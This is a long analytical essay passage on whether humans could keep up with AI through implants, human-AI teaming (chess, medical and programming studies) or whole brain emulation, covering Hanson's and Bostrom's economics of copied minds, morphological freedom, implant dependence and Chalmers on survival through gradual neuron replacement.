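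Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, thinks a human-AI cyborg would soon become, in effect, an AI system, because AI research keeps improving AI while brains stay as they are. He doubts that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with human-level AI for more than a few weeks or months. Suppose the brain and the machine in a merged person start out doing equal amounts of useful thinking, and the amount the machine does doubles every year. After ten years the brain would do less than 0.1% of the total, so a rival without the brain could do almost as much.

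Someone who does a small share of the thinking can still have a large share of the control. A company's chair does very little of its thinking but can dismiss the chief executive. A merged person might likewise set the aims and leave the rest to the machine. But this kind of control doesn't require a physical connection, and a chair who can't follow what the company is doing will mostly approve what the staff propose.

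Shulman also warns against giving an AI you don't trust the power to read and write to your brain, and says that one you do trust can understand you perfectly well through speech. He thinks implants might be more useful for reading minds, for instance to let American and Chinese leaders prove to each other that they mean to keep a treaty on AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of Ford's Model T. It may be possible in principle to build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. But anyone who knows enough to build one could have built the car long before, and the car would still come first even if work on the horse started twenty years earlier. They think the same is true of minds. If a person with an implant could run ten computers at once, an AI could run a million of them and work ten thousand times faster. They still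 want people to enhance themselves, because smarter humans might help find a way out of the danger from AI, but they don't expect those humans to win a race against AI.

The analogy works for timing, but a horse can't use a car, while a person with an implant can connect to whatever AI exists. In principle, a human and a machine together should never do worse than the machine alone, because the human can always accept the machine's answer. It therefore matters a lot whether people actually do this, and researchers have been able to test it without implants.

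### Chess

The best-known human-machine teams played chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had won 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He lost much of his advantage because the computers caught both players' tactical mistakes.

In an open chess tournament in 2005, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs with three ordinary computers, beat grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov argued that they won because they were very good at getting their machines to analyse the right positions deeply, and that this mattered more than being good at chess. For years afterwards, people cited the tournament as evidence that humans and machines working together would continue to outperform either alone.

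Then the engines improved. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows them to use engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. This could mean that people have nothing left to add, or that both sides now play so close to perfectly that neither people nor engines could add anything. Either way, clever humans seem to have reliably made strong engines stronger for between ten and twenty years. The period might be longer in jobs, which have much vaguer rules than chess.

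### What experiments on teams have found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on other tasks. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The table shows the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

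| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 (could be zero) |

People performed better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two alone. Two experiments show how much this depends on the task. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, hardly better than guessing, and together they reached only 69%. Apparently people were good enough at recognising birds to tell when the AI was wrong, but not good enough at recognising fake reviews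 to do the same.

Three limitations make the average less reliable. Using the better of two noisy scores as the standard sets it slightly too high, so part of the small overall loss may not be real. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and almost all the experiments predate today's models.

Better models make it harder for people to improve yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a person overrules it ten times. The person raises the score if more than five of those changes fix a mistake. If the AI gets 99 right, there is only one mistake to fix, so overruling it ten times lowers the score to 91 at best, however careful the person is.

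### Doctors, with and without AI

Medical trials have followed this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors got almost no benefit from GPT-4, even though it scored 16 points higher on its own than the doctors without it.

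Doctors working with AI did better in later trials. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and matched GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a system designed for collaboration, which compared the doctor's reasoning with its own and showed where they disagreed. Doctors scored 75% without it and 82 to 85% with it, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. The AI alone scored about 90%. Better design had recovered most of the accuracy lost when doctors worked with AI, but the doctors still weren't improving on what the AI could do alone.

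These trials give the AI a large advantage because someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, which is much of the work in a real clinic. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues tested what happens without this advantage. Language models given a full description of a case named a relevant condition 95% of the time. When nearly 1,300 members of the public had to describe the same cases to the models, the participants named a relevant condition in at most about a third of cases and did no better than people without a model. They left out important details or missed the right answer when the model mentioned it.

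The users had plenty of time to type the missing details, but they didn't know which ones were important. Better questions from the model would therefore help more than a faster connection, even though this looks like the kind of communication problem implants are supposed to solve.

Dividing the work seems to produce better results than having two parties judge the same thing. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, an AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, whereas normally two read every scan. Results published in 2025 showed that this approach found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. The trial did not test the AI alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the success was due to the radiologists.

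People may also get worse at the part of the work they still do. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on clinics in Poland that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths 28% of the time before the clinics adopted it and 22% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, doctors who rely on AI lose some of the skill they need to catch its mistakes.

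### Where people still add something

People have done better in work that has no single right answer. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without it, and teams with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth. Like most workplace studies, however, the experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone. Such studies can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on what the AI would produce without them.

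Estimates of how much AI helps programmers have gone out of date quickly. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the work with some of the same programmers, it estimated in early 2026 that AI saved them about 18% of their time, though the true effect could have been anywhere from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. METR thought this estimate probably understated the gain, because programmers had begun refusing to do some tasks without AI.

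The same improvement makes the human share smaller. OpenAI's agents still often need a person to step in, so for now people clearly add something, mostly by noticing when an agent has gone wrong. That contribution disappears when the agent stops going wrong or gets better than people at noticing its errors.

Some human contributions depend less on being cleverer than the machine than on knowing things it can't observe. A client knows what they want, and a patient knows where it hurts. A nurse who sees that someone has stopped eating can improve a diagnosis however good the model is at medicine. Cameras and sensors will take over some of this, but as long as people know things the machine can't observe, they can add to its work by telling it, usually in a sentence.

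## Whether uploaded humans could compete with designed minds

A brain with an implant still does its share of the thinking at its own speed. Uploading would remove this limit, because the whole mind would run on a computer. If anything derived from humans can keep pace with artificial minds for long, it is probably an upload. But uploading is much further from working than drugs, embryo selection or implants.

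### Scan, interpret, simulate

Researchers call uploading "whole brain emulation." *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a three-step plan for it. First, a laboratory scans a brain finely enough to capture every neuron and synapse. Software then traces each neuron through the images, finds its connections and estimates how strong they are. Finally, a computer simulates all the neurons together, along with a body and surroundings for the simulated brain to sense and act on.

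Scans detailed enough for uploading work only on dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought the images would need to show details 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick. A human brain is about 15 centimetres long, so scanning one would take around three million slices. Whether the person survives as the upload doesn't affect how well the upload can work.

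The main attraction of uploading is that it doesn't require understanding how the brain produces thought, only what its parts are, how they connect and how each one responds to its neighbours. This used to be a good reason to expect uploads before artificial minds, since nobody knew how to design intelligence. But developers now train artificial minds without understanding in detail how they work, so uploads have lost that advantage.

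The plan assumes that copying a brain down to some level of detail is enough to emulate it. Someone emulating an old computer can copy its logical operations and ignore the electric currents underneath. Turbulent water can't be simplified this way, because tiny swirls affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent water in this respect. Most of the workshop's experts expected one of three levels of detail to be enough. The table lists these levels and adds what each would require on H100 chips, with electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

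| What the computer tracks | Operations a second | H100 chips | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | $70 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million | $700,000 |
| Also the chemicals in each part | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 billion | $700 million |

Ten billion H100s would use about twice as much electricity as the world now generates. Carlsmith's middle estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain was far lower, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but it didn't require the software to work the way a brain does.

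The first row is the only one in which uploads have much chance of becoming cheap soon. Sandberg and Bostrom's most optimistic forecast was that a $1 million computer could run an emulation at this level by 2019. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $1 million buys about 33 H100s, a thirtieth of the number needed.

Memory may be a bigger problem than speed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a simplified mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons took the same, a human brain would need less than 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, but 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes of memory. The largest chip mentioned in the report holds 288 gigabytes, so storing one mind would take 4,500 to 9,000 of them.

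### Wiring maps and working brains

A wiring map, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which. An emulation has to behave as the original brain did, and for the same internal reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. (An employer might not care, because an imitation that does the job is just as useful. This helps artificial minds, which only have to match a person's work.)

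The table gives the position in 2025, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming circuits |
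| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Images complete, checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons | About a million | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny areas in patients | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

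Researchers can learn little from a wiring map alone. They have had one for the worm C. elegans since 1986, but their models still reproduce only some of its behaviour. The images used to make such maps mostly don't show which chemicals a synapse uses or how strongly it acts, so researchers also have to record living neurons. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the widest recordings are too slow to detect every firing.

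The fruit fly is the most advanced case. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as joint work by Janelia, Google and partners. BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project* reports 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and says people are already training simulated fly brains to play the video game Doom. Because these networks are trained on a task that flies don't perform, they have a fly's wiring but are not emulations of a fly.

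In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. The company's chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's more modest account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that every 15 milliseconds the program feeds sensory input into a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body to match. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly those neurons would steer the body. The model mostly leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

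The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the virtual body came with trained controllers for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to choose between them. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced nearly the same video. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes one of Eon's advisers, Kenneth Hayworth, who had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to agree on tests of success.

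Eon next wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. At that rate, even 50 microscopes would need the whole two years just to produce the images.

The same estimate put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and human checking of the traced neurons at $7 billion to $21 billion. AI is reducing the cost of checking. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work, partly because AI does much of the tracing. With the newest methods, checking costs about as much as imaging, at least for a cubic millimetre. If that held for a whole mouse brain, a map might cost around half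 a billion dollars.

At $100 a neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map it for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent a neuron. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a different approach, in which Stanford scientists plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it. Unless the model also reproduces the brain's inner workings, it will be closer to the diary imitation than to an upload.

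The summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. But the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away".

### An economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson has studied since 1994 how the economy would change if uploading succeeded. He expects employers to copy the most productive people many times. Suppose an upload of an excellent accountant earns $60 an hour and the hardware to run it rents for $5 an hour. Anyone who can make another copy gains $55 an hour. The extra copies push down accountants' wages until a copy earns only $5 an hour, at which point making more is no longer profitable.

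The wage ends up the same whether uploads own themselves or companies own them. A free upload that refused to work for $5 would lose the job to a copy that accepted.

Most people's uploads couldn't find work even at this wage. All human brains would need roughly the same hardware, so if the best accountant earns just enough to cover a $5 hardware rent, one who gets 10% less done earns $4.50 and can't cover it. Hanson therefore expects nearly all uploads to be copies of perhaps fewer than a thousand people.

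People who stayed biological would be in a worse position as workers, since they can't live on $5 an hour and the price of hardware would keep falling. This might take a while, though. If an upload's electricity alone cost $70 an hour, as in the first row of the roadmap's figures, the first uploads would compete only for very well-paid jobs.

Biological people could still do well as owners. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites Hanson's work suggesting that an economy based on brain emulations could double every few weeks or less. If it doubled every month and a person's shares grew with it, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year.

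Hanson's economy depends on several assumptions about law. People must be free to make unlimited copies, and companies must compete rather than agree to keep wages up. Biological owners can retire comfortably only if courts keep protecting their property when nearly all workers are uploads.

### Populations that double in days

Bostrom reaches a similar result by looking at population. An upload's copy has no childhood, so it can work and make more copies as soon as it starts running. Bostrom thinks the number of uploads could double in days or less. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population. If the number of uploads doubled every three days and output doubled every thirty, then after thirty days there would be 1,024 times as many uploads and twice as much output. The average upload would have about 0.2% of its original income.

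In practice, uploads would run out of hardware before then. If each takes 1,000 H100s, the two million H100 equivalents that Broadcom shipped in a quarter could run only 2,000 of them. Once uploads had filled all the spare computers, their population could grow only as fast as factories made chips. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument that uploads would multiply until they were too poor to make more copies. He adds that a government that promised every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying would very quickly go bankrupt.

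Bostrom's argument works even if most people wouldn't want thousands of copies of themselves, just as most people in rich countries don't want many children. It requires only a few uploads that want to multiply. If one upload in a million copies itself every week, its copies do the same, and the rest never copy themselves, the copiers are the majority after 20 weeks.

Bostrom and Hanson both assume that copying is unrestricted, and a limit on it would stop both the fall in wages and the growth in population. In Hanson's scenario, biological owners also depend on secure property rights. Bostrom doubts that such rights would always hold, but his population argument doesn't require them.

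A limit on copying would also have to apply nearly everywhere. Shulman points out that a country that allowed copying could grow so much faster than its rivals that they might drop their own limits to keep up. If its economy doubled every month while theirs barely grew, its size relative to theirs would increase about 4,000-fold in a year. The country would need enough chips, energy and factories to grow this fast, so other countries that control those would have some power to make it follow the rules.

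### Would uploads stay human?

An upload that starts as a faithful copy of a person might not remain one. In Bostrom's scenario of "mindless outsourcers", uploads outsource more and more of their mental functions until nobody conscious is left. He argues that standardisation would speed this up. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners and so earns more, which gives every mind a reason to adopt the standard. Some uploads would prefer to do their own thinking, as some people like to grow their own vegetables, but they would be less efficient and lose out over time.

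How much of its mind an upload should replace with bought modules depends on the cost of connecting them to the rest. Suppose arithmetic takes up 5% of an upload's running costs and a module does it for a hundredth as much, saving 4.95% of the total. If translating signals between the module and the rest of the mind costs more than that, the upload should keep doing its own arithmetic.

Bostrom accepts that this could rule out the scenario. Perhaps mathematics, language and decision-making modules each have to be matched to the particular others they work with, so that the most efficient bundle is about as large as a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident that modules are so interdependent. The human design may be best only for human brain tissue, which can't copy one of its parts or send large amounts of data straight to another brain.

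In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson is more optimistic about human-like minds. So far, human minds have run only on brains that hardly improve, while other software has moved to better machines every few years. Once both run on the same machines, they compete on software quality. People who expect human-like software to lose say that other software could be less biased, remember more reliably and be easier to modify. Hanson replies that the reasons he has seen count just as much against the software people already write. Human-like software also has an advantage because language, firms, law and government developed around human minds.

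When Hanson polled his Twitter followers in August 2017, only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds of software. The respondents mostly expected entirely new kinds to appear and win. Hanson thinks this is just a general belief that things change, and notes that a new kind would start at a disadvantage because nobody would have invested in it or adapted other systems to it.

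Language models, a minor research topic in 2017, have since overcome the disadvantage that Hanson described. They did so partly by learning from human writing, so they also fit human language, law and office work. This weakens the case for uploads, because language models now share the main advantage that Hanson attributed to uploads. Hanson could answer that language models are partly human-like. That would support his prediction about software, but it wouldn't help anyone who had been counting on uploads.

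Bostrom and Hanson disagree about whether moving minds onto computers would make the human arrangement of mental parts uncompetitive. Bostrom thinks it easily could, because that arrangement evolved to suit the limits of the brain. Hanson has seen no specific argument for this that wouldn't also count against ordinary software. Current AI gives some support to both views. Models often use a separate program for arithmetic, as uploads do in Bostrom's scenario, but the most capable systems are still large general models rather than bundles of narrow modules.

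Hanson and Bostrom disagree less about the outcome. Hanson claims only that human-like software is at least as likely as its known rivals to have winning descendants, and he expects those descendants to change a lot. An upload that outsourced its thinking until it became mindless would still be descended from a human. So Hanson could be right about whose descendants win even if Bostrom is right that nothing we value about people survives in them.

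One commenter on Hanson's post suggested smaller changes, such as making an upload on a telephone help line unable to take offence, or an uploaded programmer uninterested in sex or glory. They would work better, the commenter argued, since each unnecessary circuit uses up processing power. Another doubted that firms would cut features like speech and higher-level thinking, which are valuable in group work, and pointed out that living cells kept many of their systems when they became parts of larger bodies. The help-line worker would be odd but still a person, and it would take many more such changes to produce Bostrom's empty economy.

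### Copies that act as one

Shulman thinks competition would change how uploads feel about being deleted. He describes superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could use Sotala's method of repeatedly restarting a worker in a rested state, because the copies wouldn't resist being deleted.

Suppose an ordinary upload works for eight hours in every 24 and spends the rest on sleep, meals and friends. A superorganism's copies start rested, do a task and stop running, so nearly all of their time goes into work. The superorganism therefore gets about three times as much work from the same hardware. If competition has lowered pay until the superorganism only just covers its costs, an ordinary upload earns about a third of what it needs to keep running, and would need savings or property to survive.

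Superorganisms would also learn faster. They could teach a skill to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the copy that learned best and delete the others. They could also profit from the result more easily. Anyone who sells an improved upload risks having buyers copy it without paying. A superorganism could keep the improved copies to itself, and those copies would refrain from multiplying because they share its aims.

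Many people would refuse to live like this, but a superorganism needs only one suitable person to start from. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned toward the view that the person dies. Someone could also believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might accept death for their country.

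A harder problem is that copies change as they have different experiences, and might stop sharing the group's aims. Shulman proposes deleting each copy before it changes much and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. This suits short tasks, but for a long job the group would have to save a new version each time the worker learned something important, and after a few years that version could be quite different from the one the group originally tested.

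For people who stayed biological, the political effects might matter more than the lost wages. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal mind, and could assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman notes that it could use this power to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny. Either way, biological people's property would depend on the copied mind's values, and they could not strike or rebel effectively.

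War would also be more dangerous for biological people. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. Self-interested people would see that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism might accept it because it could replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware. Any biological people living there would be just as likely to die, and nobody could restore them from a saved copy.

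Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, made the argument about any intelligent software that people can copy cheaply, not only uploads. Companies already run thousands of copies of an AI model and shut each one down when its task is finished. Uploads would have to overcome a fear of death just to be as convenient for employers as artificial minds already are.

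### If artificial minds come first

Hanson's economy assumes uploads arrive before artificial minds can do the same work, which now looks unlikely. Human emulation is probably decades away, while the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every few months. By the time uploads existed, the going wage would probably be the cost of running an artificial mind. If an artificial mind needed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and an upload needed 10<sup>18</sup>, the upload would have to be a thousand times as productive to compete on electricity costs alone.

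Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so thousands of artificial researchers might speed up uploading a great deal. They could finish tracing the neurons, design faster microscopes and work out how to predict a synapse's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. The experiments would still take time, because someone has to record from living animals and image real brains. Artificial minds that could do all this would already be ahead of people at most other research, so uploads would arrive too late to preserve a human lead.

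Some people hope that uploads could make the development of AI safer. A few trusted experts might run as thousands of copies and supervise artificial minds more closely than biological people can. According to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, this depends partly on when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Uploads that arrived a few years after superintelligence couldn't supervise its creation, so emulation would have to speed up a lot or AI slow down a lot, and probably both.

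Late uploads could still matter to people who want human minds to continue. An upload that didn't have to earn a living could run slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, it would need about a thousandth of the processing power but just as much memory. It could live off its property, as biological people might, or on the generosity of whoever controlled the computers.

People who die before uploading works might still be uploaded later. Zanichelli and colleagues note that technicians can take as long as they need to image a brain once it has been chemically fixed. A richer society could therefore scan a brain preserved now, as long as the chemicals keep whatever details turn out to matter. That society would have little need for the person's work, so someone would have to want the person back for other reasons.

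## The argument that wanting freedom leads people to merge with machines

If neither implants nor uploads would keep people level with artificial minds for long, anyone who merges with a machine will probably need a reason other than winning. Freedom might be that reason. But the claim that freedom leads to convergence can mean any of three things:

- People merge because it makes them freer.
- People merge because nobody may forbid it, and once some do it, their rivals feel they have to follow.
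- People merge because they reject the controls that stopping AI would need, and then have to live alongside the AI.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Someone who gets an implant only to keep a job is giving in to competitive pressure and may feel less free than before. Someone who opposes government control of AI might not want an implant. If AI stopped improving, only the claim that merging makes people freer would still give them a reason to merge.

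### Becoming less mechanical

The philosopher Max More, in *Beyond the Machine* (1997), defended this claim in a discussion whose introductory statement called man and machine diametric opposites. More replied that people contain billions of tiny machines, including their neurons, and that this is good news because people can improve machinery. The argument has four steps:

1. People consist entirely of mechanical parts. No single neuron thinks or feels, and thoughts and feelings come from the way billions of neurons work together.
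2. Some of these parts limit what people can choose. Smokers who want to quit go on smoking, and depressed people can't simply decide to cheer up.
3. Technology can repair, replace or add to the parts.
4. People who want to run their own lives will therefore alter the parts that get in their way.

One of More's examples is emotion. The amygdala, which helps produce feelings such as fear, has many connections to the cortex, where people do most of their deliberate thinking. Few connections run the other way, so feelings easily take over a person's thoughts and are hard to turn off. More suggests adding connections between the emotional and thinking areas so that people could notice a feeling and change it.

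The first step matters less than More suggests, because the argument needs only the claim that the brain affects what people manage to choose, which hardly anyone denies. More thinks that people who believe freedom resides in a soul won't be able to see how changing the brain could increase it, but someone who believes in souls can take an antidepressant and find it easier to do what they intended.

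The last step is much weaker. More describes mostly what people could and should do with the technology, not what they will do, and expects many to feel uncomfortable with so much choice about who they are. The argument becomes a forecast only if we also assume that most people want control over themselves more than they dislike the responsibility.

The argument also doesn't show that people would choose computers in particular. More's list of promising technologies includes drugs and gene therapy as well as implants. A smoker who quits with the help of a pill has gained the freedom More describes without merging with anything. An implant that detected and damped cravings might count as a merger, since a computer would handle part of the smoker's self-control. But the smoker would have no reason to hand over any other thinking.

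More also warns that people could use the same tools to pacify others or to create "happy slaves". Such control might be hard to recognise. If an employer offered a mood implant that made a dull job feel fascinating, the workers would be content and, if asked afterwards, would say they felt free. The ex-smoker is content too, but the two cases differ in who chose the new desire and whether the person can go back.

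### A right to change and a right to refuse

More belongs to the transhumanist movement, which wants people to be able to use technology to go beyond human limits. Its main political principle is morphological freedom, the proposed right to change one's own body and brain, or to refuse such changes. Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives it from rights that most people already accept.

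Sandberg starts with the rights to life and to seek happiness. People can't protect their lives unless they can act freely, and they need freedom to seek happiness because they disagree about what it is. That freedom is worth little to a person whose body someone else controls, so people must also have a right to their own bodies. A person who is free to act and has a right to their body may therefore change it. Sandberg extends this to the brain, arguing that freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity. Preventing a change to someone's brain would keep them from states of mind they might otherwise reach.

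One can dispute that having a body entitles a person to change it. A person can own a car without having the right to drive it with no brakes. Sandberg accepts that people have obligations to one another but says these can never overrule the basic rights. That is easy to accept for green skin, Sandberg's example, but harder for a change that would let someone outwit everybody else.

Because the right is negative, nobody may force a change on anyone or prevent one, but nobody has to help pay for it either. Sandberg thinks protection from forced treatment is perhaps the most compelling reason to adopt this right. For example, a health official could save money by curing every disabled person, including those who see their disability as part of who they are. A ban on forced treatment would not fully protect these people, because the official could still call them irresponsible and a waste of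 public money for declining. Sandberg thinks they also need a recognised right to be different.

Critics say that a right to be left alone is too weak. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg describes Dale Carrico's argument that real consent requires conditions such as trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and universal healthcare. On this view, a person who accepts an implant because they can't otherwise afford to live hasn't freely chosen it, even if nobody forced them.

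Morphological freedom would permit convergence, but that is no reason to predict it. Likewise, people in most free countries have the right to emigrate, but most stay. Sandberg expects that some people will always refuse new technology, partly because refusing is also a way to express who they are. According to the later chapter, no body can be best in every respect, so there is "no implied convergence towards a single supernormality".

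This is a better argument against everyone ending up with the same kind of body than against everyone merging, since people could join themselves to computers in thousands of different ways. Sandberg also accepts that a large majority may choose a popular tool, as they did with the telephone. The right is therefore compatible with nearly everyone merging or hardly anyone doing so.

Its support for More is also weaker than it first appears. Sandberg sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a special case in which it is hard to say what the person wants. But those are the changes More most hopes for. According to the later chapter, if the right rests on people's autonomy, it can't cover changes that undermine their autonomy. So the case for the right is clearer for someone who wants a better memory than for someone who wants different desires.

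### Who controls the implant

More's extra connections would let a person calm their own fear. Ordinary neurons can't receive software updates, but if the new connections ran through a company's software, whoever could update it might also be able to calm the person's fear or increase it. The argument from freedom therefore needs the further premise that the person controls the new parts.

An implant can increase someone's freedom and still leave them dependent on a company. In an Australian trial, for example, a woman with severe epilepsy received a brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She felt more confident and more in control of her life. Then the company, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it.

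Brain monitoring raises a similar problem. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that brain sensors and implants, paired with algorithms, can predict when people are likely to be productive and when they should take a break. Workers can use these predictions to decide when to rest, but a boss who sees them can use them to decide who gets promoted.

An off-switch would help, but less as the implant did more of the user's thinking. Someone who uses an implant only for arithmetic can turn it off and find a calculator, but someone who relies on it for half of their planning would need it to work out whether they could manage without it. A company supplying such an implant could raise its prices a lot before many customers left.

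People who depend on a company can still be freer as a result. People with pacemakers depend on the manufacturer, and most of them can do far more than they could without a pacemaker. For a paralysed person who can't otherwise use a computer, an implant may be worth having even on poor terms. A healthy person has more to lose, so the contract and the law matter as much as the engineering. It would help if users owned the device, could refuse updates, and could keep it running if the company failed.

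### Would the person who chose it survive?

A person who merges with a machine to gain freedom benefits from that freedom only if they still exist afterwards. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) divides the question of survival into whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

To answer the question about consciousness, Chalmers imagines tiny devices replacing a brain's neurons one at a time. Each device does exactly what its neuron did, so the person goes on behaving normally and saying that they are conscious. There are three possibilities:

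- Consciousness disappears suddenly. Then replacing one neuron, or something even smaller, must have been enough to end it.
- Consciousness fades. Then at some stage the person might have lost all experience of colour while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.
- Consciousness stays throughout.

Chalmers thinks consciousness probably stays as devices replace living tissue, because he finds both sudden loss and fading implausible. The person's own reports can't settle the matter, because the devices would produce the same words either way. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious could accept that a person's consciousness might fade without the person noticing. But they would have to explain why living tissue matters if replacing it changes nothing that anyone can detect.

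Chalmers then asks about identity. Suppose that a surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months, and call the result after *n* months Dave<sub>n</sub>. If replacing 1% never turns Dave into somebody else, then

$$\text{Dave} = \text{Dave}_1 = \text{Dave}_2 = \dots = \text{Dave}_{100}$$

and Dave survives with no biological brain left. Anyone who disagrees seems to need a month in which the surgeon killed him. If the steps are made small enough, they have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

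They could instead say that survival comes in degrees. If each month preserved 99% of Dave and the losses compounded, about 37% of him would be left at the end. Chalmers replies that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years, so this reasoning might mean that ordinary life is gradually killing us too.

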